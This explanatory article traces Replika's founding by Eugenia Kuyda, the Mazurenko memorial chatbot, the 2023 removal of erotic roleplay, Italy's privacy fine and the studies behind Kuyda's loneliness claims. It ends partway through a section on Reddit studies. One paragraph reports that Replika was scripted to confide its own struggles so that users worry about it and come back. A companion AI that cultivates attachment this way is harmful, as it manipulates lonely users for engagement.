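# Eugenia Kuyda, founder of Replika: the origins of the app, the case for AI companions and views on their safety

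## From Luka to the Mazurenko chatbot and Replika, 2012–2022

Eugenia Kuyda is a Russian-born entrepreneur and former journalist who founded Replika, one of the first widely used AI companions. An AI companion is a chatbot designed to have an ongoing personal relationship with its user, as a friend, partner or confidant. Kuyda's company, Luka, opened Replika to the public in November 2017, five years before ChatGPT appeared, and she remained its chief executive until 2025. Luka's first product was a chatbot that recommended restaurants. After Kuyda's friend Roman Mazurenko died, she and her engineers made a memorial chatbot in his name, which is a chatbot built from a dead person's messages to answer in their manner. Replika followed, but the idea behind it predates Mazurenko's death by a few years, though accounts of the app tend to begin there.

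### Luka and the restaurant chatbot

Kuyda worked as a reporter in Moscow, sometimes undercover, and edited the city magazine Afisha. After business school she joined a Russian telecoms businessman who wanted to turn prepaid phone accounts into bank accounts. Few customers had smartphones, so the bank would have to work by text message, and Kuyda wrote a chatbot for it. She recalled in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Eugenia Kuyda* (2020) that it had a few if-then rules and a friendly manner, which she hoped would keep customers from leaving. She travelled to poor factory towns to interview people who had tried it. One woman, who worked at a glass factory, began to cry and said that no one really cared for her that much. Kuyda came away thinking that people were ready for this, although the technology of 2012 was not.

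Kuyda probably started experimenting in 2012 and had a company by 2013, but sources give different dates. On the podcast she dated the work on conversational software to 2012. In Platformer's *This founder isn’t hiring junior engineers anymore* (2026), an interview with the journalist Casey Newton, she said 2013, and gave part of the credit to a friend who had shown her word2vec, a method for turning words into numbers that a computer can compare. Newton's earlier article for The Verge, *When her best friend died, she rebuilt him using artificial intelligence* (2016), also points to 2013, since it reports that Kuyda had been building Luka for two years when Mazurenko died. A listing by SVIEF, a Silicon Valley entrepreneurs' forum, gives 2015, which looks like the year of the move to California.

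Luka went through Y Combinator, the startup incubator, in the winter of 2014–15, although some accounts put it around 2012. In March 2015 Kuyda told Jonathon Triest, in the Product Hunt thread *(704) 448-LUKA*, that the incubator had accepted Luka at the very end of December and that the whole team had left Moscow within a week.

The restaurant app came out on 24 February 2015 and a text-message version on 17 March, according to Product Hunt's *Luka*. A user in San Francisco could ask for a quiet place for dinner and get one suggestion, then another on request. Reviewed's *This AI App Knows Where You're Eating Tonight* noted that Luka, unlike Siri and Google Now at the time, could remember what a user had said earlier in a conversation. Luka trained a neural network on 35 million lines of English text, enough to handle questions about vegetarian dishes and valet parking. Kuyda told Fridman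 that the company built 40 or 50 chatbots and that hardly anyone used them.

### The Mazurenko chatbot

Roman Mazurenko ran magazines, festivals and parties in Moscow before he founded Stampsy, a tool for making digital magazines. He and Kuyda met in 2008 and later shared an apartment in San Francisco. On 28 November 2015, while he was in Moscow waiting for a US visa, a speeding car hit him on a crossing, and he died in hospital the same day. He had posted very little on social media, and Kuyda was left mostly with thousands of text messages.

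She also had a video on her computer of Mazurenko pitching a startup about death to Y Combinator, which turned him down. He proposed burying people under trees, with a digital display for each, and Kuyda remembers him talking about avatars that would hold a dead person's memories. He died before making a will, so the pitch is about the closest the project came to having his consent, though everyone Newton interviewed thought the experiment would have delighted him.

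In February 2016 Kuyda asked her engineers to build a neural network in Russian, at first without saying why. They trained it on more than 30 million lines of Russian text to teach it the language. Kuyda then copied hundreds of her exchanges with Mazurenko from the messaging app Telegram, leaving out a handful that seemed too personal to share. Ten friends and relatives, including his parents, contributed their own exchanges, which came to more than 8,000 lines. Kuyda later gave a figure of 10,000 messages, which may include hers. The engineers tuned the bot to reply with one of Mazurenko's messages when one fit, and with generic Russian otherwise. Only a small percentage of its responses contained his actual words.

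The first version of the chatbot was a retrieval model, which picks its replies from a stock of existing messages. Such a model scores each stored message on how well it follows what the user has just typed, and returns the best one. When Kuyda asked the bot who its best friend was, it told her not to show her insecurities. The reply hardly answered her question, but it sounded to her like Mazurenko.

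Later in 2016 Luka moved the bot to a generative model, which composes its reply word by word. Suppose the stored messages are "I need to rest" and "the new design is late". A retrieval model can return only one of those two lines. A generative model trained on both might answer a question about the weekend with "the design can wait, I need to rest", which fits better but which Mazurenko never wrote. The bot became more flexible but lost some of what his friends had valued in it. Sergey Fayfer, who had handed over four years of messages, told Newton he was struck that the phrases were really Mazurenko's. The generic Russian had already made that doubtful for any given reply, and the generative model could also produce new sentences that sounded exactly like him.

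On 24 May 2016 Kuyda announced the bot on Facebook and opened it to anyone with the Luka app. Its replies could be disarming. Futility Closet's *Next Best Thing* (2019) reproduces an exchange in which Kuyda asks the bot how it is, and it says that it is a little down and hopes she isn't doing anything interesting without it.

Most of the people who wrote to Kuyda approved, but four friends told her separately that the project disturbed them and that they would not use it. Vasily Esmanov, a former colleague of Mazurenko's, complained in public that she had rushed out something half-baked. He thought she had missed the lesson of "Be Right Back", an episode of the TV series *Black Mirror* in which a bereaved woman orders a copy of her dead fiancé and eventually locks it in an attic. Mazurenko's mother, Victoria, replied that the bot had continued her son's life and saved his family's, and that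 she was getting to know him better through it. His father, Sergei, an engineer, found it hard to read answers from what he knew to be a program, especially when they were wrong.

Better software would have addressed Esmanov's complaint about the execution and part of Sergei's, but it would have made Dima Ustinov's worse. Ustinov, who was walking with Mazurenko when the car hit him, feared that people would use such bots to hide from their grief, and a more convincing imitation would make that easier. Kuyda had the same doubt. She'd had nightmares during the work, and wondered aloud to Newton whether the bot was a way of letting go or just a dead person in the attic. By the autumn she felt more at peace and compared talking to it to sending a message in a bottle. This is one mourner's report from less than a year after the death, so it is weak evidence of how memorial chatbots affect grief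 in general.

A chatbot made from someone's messages will take on the mood of the years in which they wrote them. The bot told Newton that it was depressed and having trouble focusing, and Newton suspected that the texts came from a low point in Mazurenko's life. Mazurenko's last year had gone badly, with his startup failing.

### From a bot that listens to Replika

Kuyda had expected friends to talk to the bot, but strangers did too, and she told Fridman that they used it as a confession booth. Several users let her read anonymised logs of their chats. Many told Mazurenko that they missed him, and one man repeatedly wrote long messages about a bad time at work. They kept writing even though, by Kuyda's own description, the bot barely made sense. She decided that its main purpose was listening. She thought Luka might be able to build software that listened well enough to help, even if it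 could not yet build software that talked well.

The logs support only part of this. They show that people will confide in software that answers badly, but not whether confiding helped them. In 2016, the evidence on that question was the tone of some conversations that users had agreed to share. Anyone who tried the bot once and found it pointless or upsetting would barely appear in those conversations.

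Kuyda was already half persuaded. She told Fridman that at some point before Mazurenko's death, her team spent a few weeks rating their daily conversations from one, for a conversation they would pay to avoid, to ten, for one they would pay to have. Calls to the cable company and conversations about scheduling scored one. Conversations with therapists, coaches and old friends scored high, and those with strangers on trains did fairly well. In the best conversations, the team members had done most of the talking, which suggested that people wanted a listener. In the Platformer interview, however, she places this thought after the death, so the order is uncertain. In *Introducing Luka messaging and his fleet of AI friends*, published on 31 March 2016, before the memorial chatbot was public, Kuyda (2016) promised an AI that loves its user and named making Luka "your friend" as the company's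 mission. The strangers' confessions seem to have confirmed a hunch she had held since the glass factory rather than prompted it.

In its early form, in October 2016, Replika was a cross between a diary and a personal assistant. It asked its users questions and learned to imitate their texting style. Kuyda imagined that it might one day negotiate the cable bill on their behalf and remain after their deaths, as the Mazurenko bot had after his. The name Replika comes from this plan to copy the user. That December, Software Engineering Daily's *Bot Memorial with Eugenia Kuyda* described the product as a personal AI friend for anyone, and the idea of copying the user became less prominent.

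Her engineers were sceptical, with reason. The best available technique for generating dialogue in 2016 was the sequence-to-sequence model, in which one part of a neural network converts the incoming message into numbers and another part turns those numbers into a reply, one word at a time. In 2015, Google had published a paper applying it to conversation. No company sold such models, so Luka had to train its own. Kuyda told Platformer that they mostly produced non sequiturs. She went ahead because she thought success would depend less on what the technology could do than on "human vulnerabilities". Some people, she reasoned, wanted so badly to be heard that they would put up with the nonsense. They would be the first users, and the app would appeal to more people as the models improved.

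This has held up well as a business forecast. It also means that Replika's intended first users were the people who most needed company, and whose need made a poor product acceptable. Kuyda was open about this. She compared the app to God, whom many people talk to without getting much of an answer, and to dates on which she had half listened, said "tell me more", and heard afterwards that it was the best conversation the man had ever had.

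Kuyda found support for the plan in the work of Carl Rogers, an American psychologist whose *On Becoming a Person* she calls the most important book for Replika. In her account, therapists before Rogers looked for what was wrong with a patient and tried to fix it, whereas Rogers assumed that people tend to grow if someone provides the right relationship. The therapist offers deep understanding and unconditional positive regard, meaning full acceptance of the person, and does so as genuinely as possible.

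Rogers's approach appealed to a company with weak models because a therapist of this kind can say little and does not need to be witty or well informed. Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT had already relied on this in ELIZA, a 1966 program that picked keywords out of a user's sentences and turned them into questions. After reading Rogers, Kuyda realised that ELIZA was a parody of him, and she used the parodied method as a design for Replika. Acceptance is simple to program, since the software only has to refrain from criticism. Understanding and genuineness are harder, and Kuyda did not claim that Replika had them. Her version therefore leaves out much of Rogers's approach, which asked the therapist to be genuine. In 2020 she called machine conversation a bunch of "parlor tricks" and said that if a machine seemed self-aware to the person talking to it, that was probably enough.

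### The app from its launch to 2022

Luka ran a closed test of Replika in 2016. Dmitry Pyanov, a friend of Mazurenko's who worked on the first version, writes that a million people were on the waiting list before the app reached the App Store. The early design borrowed from the Tamagotchi, an electronic pet that its owner has to look after. A July 2017 listing, reproduced in Innolope Pulse's *Replika*, described an AI friend that the user teaches and that keeps a journal of the user's life. Replika launched publicly that November. According to Pyanov, the team also built classifiers that detected talk of self-harm and sent hotline numbers, and it reminded users that the AI was experimental and not to be trusted.

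A new user chose a name and a look for their Replika and began to chat by text, or later by voice. Some users also invented fictional characters with hand-drawn portraits, or built games. By 2020 users could also choose whether the Replika was a friend or a romantic partner, and many chose romance. The Replika kept a diary that the user could read, and sometimes wrote them a poem. The lockdowns that year brought in many new users, and during them Luka added augmented reality, which made the avatar seem to stand in the user's living room. Kuyda hoped this would draw people out of their phones. She admitted to Fridman that even a perfect AI friend might leave people more cut off from each other.

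The first Replika was always cheerful and kept the conversation on the user. Luka's team came to think that a deeper connection had to run both ways, and scripted conversations in which the Replika confessed to its own struggles and asked for help. This went against the original idea, and listening to someone does not require it. It gives users a friend to worry about, which is a stronger reason to come back than having someone who listens. It also moves Replika some way from Rogers's approach, in which the therapist is there for the client.

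The models behind Replika changed almost completely. At first, writers scripted most of what Replika said, and a retrieval model supplied the rest. Generative models were so unreliable that Luka first introduced them as a novelty. Sending a cake emoji turned on "cake mode", in which a chatty generative model wrote replies that users could rate with a thumbs up or down. Transformers, the network design behind today's language models, greatly improved retrieval. Kuyda thought generated replies became good enough for regular use with GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. In 2020 Luka got early access to its successor, GPT-3, and fine-tuned it on Replika's data.

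By the time of the podcast, several models generated replies to each message and another selected the best one. About one reply in five came from GPT-3. Kuyda said that the machine-written replies were now better than the scripted ones. The software still used scripts for memory because the models could not keep facts consistent from one conversation to the next. It stored details such as a user's job or marital status in a profile, and a script looked them up.

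Luka judged these changes by asking users after a conversation whether they felt better, worse or the same. In 2020 users answered "better" for 80% of conversations, and GPT-3 had added three or four percentage points. The figure is useful for comparing models, but it comes from people who had chosen to use the app and were rating their mood just after a chat. Kuyda pointed out that a bottle of vodka can also improve someone's mood in the short run.

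Replika had about 2 million users in January 2018 and 10 million in January 2023. Kuyda put the total above 30 million in August 2024, and Platformer reported in 2026 that the company claims more than 40 million. Most of the growth came after ChatGPT had made chatbots familiar. These are cumulative totals that include people who have left, and no figures for active users accompany them.

The app was free to download and made its money from subscriptions, which let users choose a partner, spouse, sibling or mentor instead of only a friend. It is unclear how many users paid. One circulating figure is about a quarter, but that is hard to reconcile with Kuyda's statement in 2020 that the most active users lived in small towns, often had very old Android phones and did not have much money. She also told Fridman that Luka's business model was optimised for making people feel less lonely, though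 charging for the closer relationships suggests a slightly different priority.

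## Romantic use, the Italian order and the removal of erotic roleplay, 2023–2025

Kuyda says that nobody at Luka expected users to fall in love with Replika. In *Replika is building your next friend*, a late 2024 interview for Pioneers of AI, she told the host, Rana el Kaliouby, that she had imagined a friendship, or perhaps a kind of journal. That fits the diary-like Replika of 2016, but romance was already an option by 2020. By early 2023, subscribers could also have sexual conversations, which they called erotic roleplay, with their Replika. Luka removed erotic roleplay in February 2023 and restored it for some users seven weeks later.

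### How many users wanted romance

Estimates of romantic use range from 60% to "only a small number", partly because they count different things. The 60% is the share of paying users who said they had a romantic relationship with the chatbot. Its cited sources are a 2018 Forbes article and a March 2023 Bloomberg article, so it describes the app around the time of the removal or earlier. In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) put the share at roughly half of all users, citing a 2022 case study that De Freitas co-wrote. In their own surveys, 37% of 101 users and 49% of 120 users saw their Replika as a partner. They recruited both groups from Replika's online communities, where the most attached users are likely to gather.

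Business Insider reported in October 2023 that, by the company's own figure, explicit chats had made up 5% of conversations. Because this is a share of conversations, romantic use could still have been common. Kuyda told el Kaliouby that users usually talk to their Replika a couple of times a day, with one long session before bed. At three conversations a day, or about 20 a week, the company's figure could be right even if every user had one explicit chat a week.

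In an October 2025 interview, published the following February as *AI Can't Replace a Therapist, But Millions Use It Like One*, Rödder put it to Kuyda that many users on Reddit describe intimate relationships with their Replikas. Kuyda said that this was not true and that, as far as the company knew, "only a small number" of people used the app for romance. She gave no figure, but a rough estimate is possible for 2023. Kahn (2023), in *Stigma of dating a chatbot will fade, Replika CEO predicts*, reports the company's claim of 2 million active users and 500,000 paying subscribers. (This is probably the source of the circulating claim that a quarter of users pay, which makes sense for active users but not for everyone who ever signed up.) If 60% of those subscribers had a romantic relationship with their Replika, that is 300,000 people, or 15% of active users, not counting anyone who had one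 on the free version.

Kuyda's answer looks wrong as a description of the people who were paying for Replika in 2023. It is defensible if she meant everyone who has ever installed the app, and usage may have changed by 2025.

### The order and the removal

On 2 February 2023 Italy's data protection authority, Garante privacy, ordered Luka to stop processing the data of people in Italy. Its final decision, *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025), sets out the reasons at length. Luka said that Replika was for adults, but registration asked only for a name, an email address and a gender. The app did not block users who made it clear that they were minors, and those users could receive sexually explicit replies. The authority also objected to the privacy policy because it did not explain the legal basis for each use of people's data. Luka had 20 days to comply or face a fine of up to €20 million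 or 4% of its worldwide revenue, and it blocked access from Italy.

Within days, Replikas everywhere stopped engaging with sexual messages and answered "let's change the subject" instead. De Freitas and colleagues date the change to 3 February and note that Luka did not warn users. Vice reported on 17 February that Kuyda said the company had never intended Replika for erotic conversation. Users replied that Luka had drawn them in with sexually suggestive advertisements. Kuyda may have been describing the original plan, but by 2023 erotic roleplay was part of what subscribers were paying for. On Reddit, people wrote about heartbreak and sexual rejection, and the moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines.

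De Freitas and colleagues say that the order caused the removal. The timing supports them, as does a letter of 31 March in which Luka told the authority what it had done since the order, including setting new limits on sexual conversation. But the order covered only Italy, where Luka had already shut the app off, whereas the removal was worldwide. The authority's main worry about sexual content was that children could reach it, which a working age check would have dealt with.

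Kuyda did not mention Italy when she explained the removal of erotic roleplay. Kahn reports that in July 2023 she told a Fortune conference the change was necessary to make the chatbots safe and commercially acceptable for most users. In 2024 she told Pioneers of AI that language models had improved so quickly that Luka had to rush its safety work, and that some of the updates went too far. El Kaliouby mentions that users had complained of Replikas sexting them unprompted, which is another possible reason. The Italian order may have sped up a change that Luka already had reasons to make. The letter shows that Luka presented the limits to the regulator as a safeguard, but not that it introduced them because of the regulator.

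Luka restored erotic roleplay on 24 March 2023 for people who had signed up before 1 February, by letting them return to the earlier version of their Replika. Some accounts say May, but March is almost certainly right, because the Reuters report they cite is dated 25 March and Luka's letter of 31 March already describes sexual conversation as open to existing users and closed to new ones. Tangermann, in *Replika CEO*, calls the restoration a capitulation, though it was only partial. By July, Luka had created a separate brand, Blush, for everyone else who wanted romance or sex from a chatbot.

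### What users lost

Kuyda says she spoke by phone with hundreds of upset users, and she concluded that abrupt changes were the problem. She told el Kaliouby that people are happy when ChatGPT becomes much smarter overnight, but a Replika user whose model changes overnight feels that their partner is gone. If she woke up to find her husband five times smarter, she said, she would ask for the regular one back. Luka therefore introduced a version history that lets users return to earlier models. Kuyda thinks people should always be able to keep the model they had when they signed up.

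The comparison is a little kind to Luka, since the February 2023 update gave users a partner that rejected their advances, not a cleverer one. De Freitas and colleagues studied both situations. They first collected 12,793 posts that 3,784 users had made on Reddit's Replika forums in January and February 2023, and used software to classify their tone. Before the update, there were about 23 negative and 24 positive posts a day. Afterwards there were 141 negative and 60 positive, and many of the apparently joyful posts were ironic, nostalgic or gave tips for getting round the filter. The researchers found no such shift in the same weeks of 2022 or around a different Replika update in June 2023.

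Posts mentioning mental health problems rose from 4 (0.13% of posts) to 63 (0.65%), and those mentioning refunds rose from 3 to 321. The researchers read 100 of the posts that the software had labelled sad. In 60, users linked their sadness to changes in their Replika, and in 40, to losing it altogether.

This is good evidence that the update upset the people on these forums, and that many of them experienced it as a loss. It is weaker evidence that the update harmed their mental health. Sixty-three posts is a small share of nearly ten thousand, and posts can't show how long anyone's distress lasted or how users who never posted reacted. But the forums would also miss anyone who was badly affected and left.

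To test cause and effect, the researchers asked 320 users of various AI companions to imagine an update. Some imagined that their companion stayed the same, and others that it turned cold and rejected their attempts to spend time together. Half of each group also read that they could go back to the original. Participants then rated how much they would mourn, on a scale of 0 to 100:

| Imagined update | No way back | Option to go back |
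|---|---|---|
| Companion unchanged | 8 | 16 |
| Companion turns cold | 51 | 39 |

The researchers' explanation is identity discontinuity, the user's sense that the companion is no longer the same. Participants who felt this more strongly also expected to mourn more, and the option to go back reduced the feeling. When nothing had changed, the option seems to have done slight harm, perhaps because it made people suspect a hidden difference.

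A second experiment, with 302 users, comes closer to Kuyda's husband example. Participants who imagined a companion with much better language skills rated mourning at 21, compared with 14 for no change. The rating was 40 among those who imagined that the upgrade also let it talk to thousands of other people and be deeply in love with over 600 of them. So an improvement can hurt by itself, as Kuyda says, but the effect is small. A change that looked like rejection or infidelity bothered people much more. None of these experiments compared a sudden change with a gradual one, so they don't test her point about abruptness. They also measure how people expect to feel about an imaginary update, which may differ from how they would feel about a real one.

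Version history does reasonably well here, although a companion that turned cold still led to much more mourning than one that never changed, even when the earlier version was still available. Kuyda does not discuss what happens when a company changes a model because the old one was unsafe. Letting existing users keep the old model then leaves the people most attached to it with the unsafe version. Users can also keep an old model only as long as the company is willing to run it.

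Some users felt close to their Replikas, which helps explain the strength of the reaction. The 101 people in De Freitas and colleagues' first survey rated their relationship with Replika above their relationship with a close friend and below only that with a close family member. They also felt about as close to colleagues and acquaintances as to apps and brands, which suggests they were unusually solitary. In the second survey, which Kuyda's company helped distribute, users expected to mourn their Replika more than any other product they were asked about, but less than a pet.

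*Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026) describes later work in which De Freitas and colleagues also examined the launch of OpenAI's GPT-5. It also describes a separate study of 30 disruptions to AI companions, which found immediate rises in expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal feeling on Reddit.

### The Italian fine

The Italian case went on for two more years. In June 2023 the authority agreed to suspend its order if Luka met several conditions, including a clearer privacy policy and an age gate that asked users their age without requiring proof. Luka also promised to offer Italian users only a free version and a paid romantic version, neither with sexual content. In February 2024 the authority notified Luka of the infringements it alleged, and the company did not reply.

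The decision came on 10 April 2025. Garante privacy's *AI* (2025), a press release of 19 May, puts the fine at €5 million. The authority confirmed its 2023 objections to the privacy policy, the missing legal basis and the lack of age checks. Luka had claimed in a May 2023 letter that its mobile app had an age gate before the order.

The authority also tested the age gate that Luka had since added and found it easy to bypass. A child who had registered with a false birth date could later enter the real one and keep using the app. A user the app had turned away was supposed to wait 24 hours before trying again, but could get in immediately by opening a private browser window and entering a different email address, even an invented one. The authority gave Luka 30 days to fix the remaining faults and opened a second inquiry into how the company trains its models.

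When Rödder brought up the fine in October 2025, Kuyda said that the matter "has been resolved" and had mainly concerned simple things, such as whether Replika had an age gate, which it now did. This seems inconsistent with Luka's claim to have had one all along. She did not mention the findings on the legal basis and the privacy policy, or the authority's view that the new gate still did not work properly. An appeal against the decision was pending in May 2025. The parties may have settled the matter by October, but Kuyda did not say how.

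### What happens to the conversations

Kuyda told el Kaliouby in 2024 that Luka stores users' chats because people want to see their history, and that it stores them in anonymised pieces that would be hard to trace to anyone. She said the company does not train its models on conversations in the app, but that users' feedback was constantly helping to update the models.

Luka's May 2023 letter to the Italian authority is more specific. To improve its language model, the company used people's reactions to individual replies, their ratings of whole conversations, and "snippets", short pieces of conversation that show what a user was reacting to. It removed names and other identifiers and shuffled the snippets. Luka maintained that this did not count as using personal data. But snippets are still parts of conversations, so either the practice had changed by late 2024 or Kuyda's denial was too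 broad. This matters because users may have told a Replika things they would not want in a training set, even without their name attached.

In May 2023 the Mozilla Foundation, which reviews the privacy of apps, called Replika one of the worst apps it had ever reviewed. It criticised Replika's weak password requirements, its sharing of personal data with advertisers, and its recording of users' messages, photos, videos and voice. Kuyda confirmed that the app stores messages and gave a fair reason for it. Luka had told the Italian authority that it did not use conversations for marketing. Both this statement and Mozilla's criticism could be true, since an app can share other personal data with advertisers. Kuyda did not answer the complaint about passwords when she spoke to el Kaliouby. By October 2025 Luka was testing a version of Replika that could connect to a user's email, calendar and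 purchases, which would increase the amount of data a weak password could expose.

### Marriage and paying for intimacy

In August 2024 The Verge asked Kuyda whether it was all right for people to marry their chatbots. She said it was, as long as it made them happier in the long run and, as Tangermann quotes her, less lonely and more connected to other people. Kuyda thinks most users understand that a Replika is not a real person, and that for many the romance is a fantasy that eventually ends. She described a man who began a relationship with a Replika after a hard divorce and later found a human girlfriend.

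Her condition is stricter than it sounded in the headlines, since a marriage that made someone content but cut them off from everyone else would fail it. It is also hard to apply, because users have to judge the long-term effects while still in the relationship, and Luka would have to follow people for years to know how often the condition holds. Tangermann doubts that the divorced man is typical, and reads the 2023 outcry as a sign that many users had not fully grasped that their partner was software. That inference is weak, because people can grieve for something they know to be artificial.

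His point about the gap between what Kuyda says and what the company sells is better supported. She told The Verge that Luka was definitely not building romance-based chatbots, a year after the company had launched one called Blush. The description of Replika's "spouse" setting invited subscribers to exchange vows and roleplay married life. A subscription cost $19.99 a month, or $299.99 for life.

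Luka told the Italian authority that charging for adult content keeps it away from minors, and that payment card details serve as an extra check on age. Rödder suggested to Kuyda that the paywall might also tie people more closely to the app if they want an intimate relationship with their Replika. Kuyda agreed that it did, "like with any big product", and asked why not, if it helps someone feel better. This is a lower standard than the one she set for marriage, where feeling better had to last and had to include other people. Her answer also doesn't address the conflict of interest in her own success story, since a man who leaves his Replika for a girlfriend has less reason to keep paying for it.

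De Freitas and colleagues found that lifetime subscribers felt closer to their Replikas than monthly or yearly ones did. Paying may deepen the attachment, as Rödder fears, but the more attached users may also be the ones willing to pay $300.

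## Kuyda's claims about loneliness and what studies found, 2024–2026

Kuyda set out her case for AI companions in a 2024 TED talk, which Simpol's *The promise, peril of AI companionship* quotes at length. She blamed today's loneliness crisis on mobile phones and social media, not AI companions. She described users whose Replikas had helped them reconnect with other people, including a widower who began dating again and a student with social anxiety who gained confidence. She also cited two studies. She said that one, with Stanford, had shown that Replika improves wellbeing and "even curbs suicidal ideation in 3 percent of cases", and that another, from Harvard, had shown that it reduces loneliness. She made much the same case to Rödder in October 2025, adding that Luka had "shown that it's possible to build something really beautiful" and wanted Replika to help people flourish.

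Kuyda's claim that loneliness came first is correct. Estimates from 2017 and 2021 already put the share of Americans with chronic loneliness between 30% and 60%, and Replika had only about 2 million users in early 2018. But this doesn't rule out that AI companions make loneliness worse, and Kuyda thinks they might. In the same talk, she called them potentially the most dangerous technology humans have ever created, because people with a perfect companion would have even less reason to talk to each other. Researchers can test her other claims, which are about how Replika affects its users.

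### The Stanford survey and the 3%

Maples, Cerit and colleagues (2024), in *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots*, surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika. In late 2021 they emailed people picked at random from a list of the app's users, and accepted students aged 18 or over who had used it for more than a month. About three quarters were in the US. The survey took 40 to 60 minutes, and each participant received a $20 gift card. All four researchers worked at Stanford, and a Stanford seed grant paid for the study, as they noted a month later in an *Author Correction* (2024). The list of users presumably came from Luka, and Kuyda calls the survey "our first study".

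The students filled in standard questionnaires on loneliness and on how much support they felt they had from others. They could also answer 13 open questions about their lives and Replika, and the researchers sorted those answers into themes. On the loneliness questionnaire, 90% of the students scored as lonely and 43% as severely or very severely lonely, yet 90% also felt they had medium to high support. Half described Replika as a friend or companion, 18% described something like therapy, and 24% credited it with changes in how they acted or thought. Some students fell into several of these groups, while 37% reported no benefit.

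The 3% is 30 students who wrote, without being asked about it, that Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide. One said it had at least once been "solely responsible for me not taking my own life". Their accounts deserve to be taken seriously, because they know better than anyone else what happened to them. Others may have had the same experience and not mentioned it, since nobody asked.

The 3% figure does not measure how often Replika prevents suicide, because the study did not establish how many of the 1,006 students had been suicidal. If 60 had, Replika helped half of them, and if 300 had, it helped a tenth. The study also lacked a comparison group of similar students without Replika. Most people who think about suicide do not attempt it, so some of the 30 might not have done so even without the app. The sample also leaves out anyone who stopped using Replika within a month and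 any users who died by suicide.

Kuyda's phrase "in 3 percent of cases" leaves out that the figure comes from 30 students' answers. Applied to the 30 million users she claimed in 2024, 3% would be 900,000 people, and 30 answers are far too little evidence for that. The review *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* also gives the figure as 3% of Replika users, without mentioning that they were students.

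Replika has also changed since then. In late 2021 it combined GPT-3 with scripts, including therapeutic exchanges written by clinical psychologists from the University of California, Berkeley, and it referred users who mentioned suicide to crisis hotlines. Some of the benefit may have come from the scripts and the hotlines, and later versions might do better or worse.

The survey also has the best evidence for Kuyda's claim that Replika adds to human relationships. Among the students outside the group of 30, 23% said it had stimulated their relationships with other people and 8% said it had displaced them. Among the 30, the figures were 37% and 13%. These ratios are encouraging, but 69% of the larger group reported neither effect. The answers also depend on people noticing the effect. People will probably remember practising a difficult conversation with a Replika before having it, but they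 may not connect the app with seeing friends a little less each month.

The survey can't show whether Replika made anyone less lonely, because the researchers measured loneliness only once. A larger share of the students were lonely than the 53% usually reported for American students, but that may be because lonely students are more likely to download Replika. Even that explanation is uncertain, because *Digital Companionship* (2025) found Replika and ChatGPT users largely similar on most mental health indicators.

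### The Harvard experiments

The Harvard work tested effects on loneliness directly, but not with Replika. De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) say in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* that Kuyda and her investors prompted the research by telling them in an interview that people used the app because they were lonely and that it helped.

For their main comparison, the researchers recruited 601 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay. They assigned participants to spend 15 minutes on one of several activities and measured their loneliness before and after. The researchers' own chatbot ran on a version of GPT-3, with instructions to be a creative and very talkative companion called Jessie. Some participants knew Jessie was an AI, and others were told they were talking to a person.

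| 15 minutes of | Participants | Loneliness before | Loneliness after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking to the chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Talking to the chatbot, believing it was a person | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 |
| Talking to another participant | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| Watching YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 |

The chatbot reduced loneliness by about seven points out of 100, as much as another person did. The drop for YouTube was small enough to be due to chance. This supports Kuyda's case, but the other person was a stranger doing the same paid task, so the result is weak evidence of how a chatbot compares with a friend. The groups were small, partly because about half the recruits failed a check on whether they had understood the questions. The results held when the researchers included most of those people.

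A second experiment lasted a week. This time the chatbot ran on GPT-4 and remembered earlier conversations, and 314 people talked to it for 15 minutes every day. A control group of 362 only rated their loneliness once a day. In the chatbot group, average loneliness was 36.6 before a conversation and 30.7 after it, and it fell during the conversation on each of the seven days.

The researchers conclude that the chatbot consistently reduces loneliness over a week. People felt less lonely after each conversation, but most of the relief seems to have worn off by the next day. If it had lasted, they would have started each conversation about six points less lonely than they started the one before. Loneliness in the chatbot group fell by only about one point a day, and it fell at least as fast in the control group. The researchers suspect that people found the daily check-ins themselves supportive.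 Daily relief is still worth having, and many things that help with loneliness need repeating. But it is a more modest benefit than the way out of the loneliness epidemic that Kuyda told Rödder companion apps could offer.

To find out why the chatbot worked, the researchers also compared a caring companion with an assistant that showed no empathy and with a much simpler bot. The chatbot's conversational skill made some difference, but making people feel heard mattered more. Kuyda had counted on this in 2016, when Luka's models could barely hold a conversation.

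Replika itself appears only in a study of App Store reviews. Of 14,440 Replika reviews, 19.5% mentioned loneliness, compared with 0.4% of ChatGPT reviews. Of the Replika reviews that mentioned loneliness, 89% were positive. This is good evidence that lonely people use Replika and that many of them like it but, as De Freitas and colleagues acknowledge, poor evidence that it reduces loneliness, since lonely people may just give higher ratings.

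So Kuyda was wrong to tell the TED audience that Harvard had shown Replika reduces loneliness. Fifteen minutes with Replika would probably reduce loneliness about as much as 15 minutes with Jessie, because the technology is similar. But the concerns about Replika are mostly about people who have spent months with it, fallen in love with it or paid for it, and none of the participants had done any of that with Jessie.

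Kuyda's account was less accurate by October 2025, when she told Rödder that Luka had worked with Harvard on a study, "published in Nature", which found that Replika can make people less lonely and less suicidal. This combined two separate pieces of research. The finding about suicide came from Stanford and appeared in *npj Mental Health Research*, a specialist journal from the publisher of *Nature*. The Harvard experiments were about loneliness and came out as a working paper. Kuyda had matched the universities to the findings correctly in 2024, so this was probably a slip, but it made a finding based on survey answers sound like the result of a Harvard experiment published in *Nature*.

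### What Replika users post on Reddit

Studies of longer-term Replika use are less favourable. In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) followed 1,984 Replika users on Reddit for a year before and a year after their first post on a Replika forum. They matched these users with thousands of people who posted about chatbots such as ChatGPT, voice assistants such as Alexa, or neither. The matching accounted for how often people posted, the words they used and how often they had already expressed distress. Software then estimated the share of each person's posts that expressed loneliness, depression or suicidal thoughts.

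The researchers subtracted the change in each comparison group from the change among Replika users. By this measure, the share of posts expressing loneliness rose by an estimated 0.4 to 0.6 percentage points, depending on the comparison group, and the share expressing suicidal thoughts rose by 0.6 to 1.4 points. Posts expressing depression also rose relative to all three groups. Replika users wrote more about other people, which the researchers count as a good sign.

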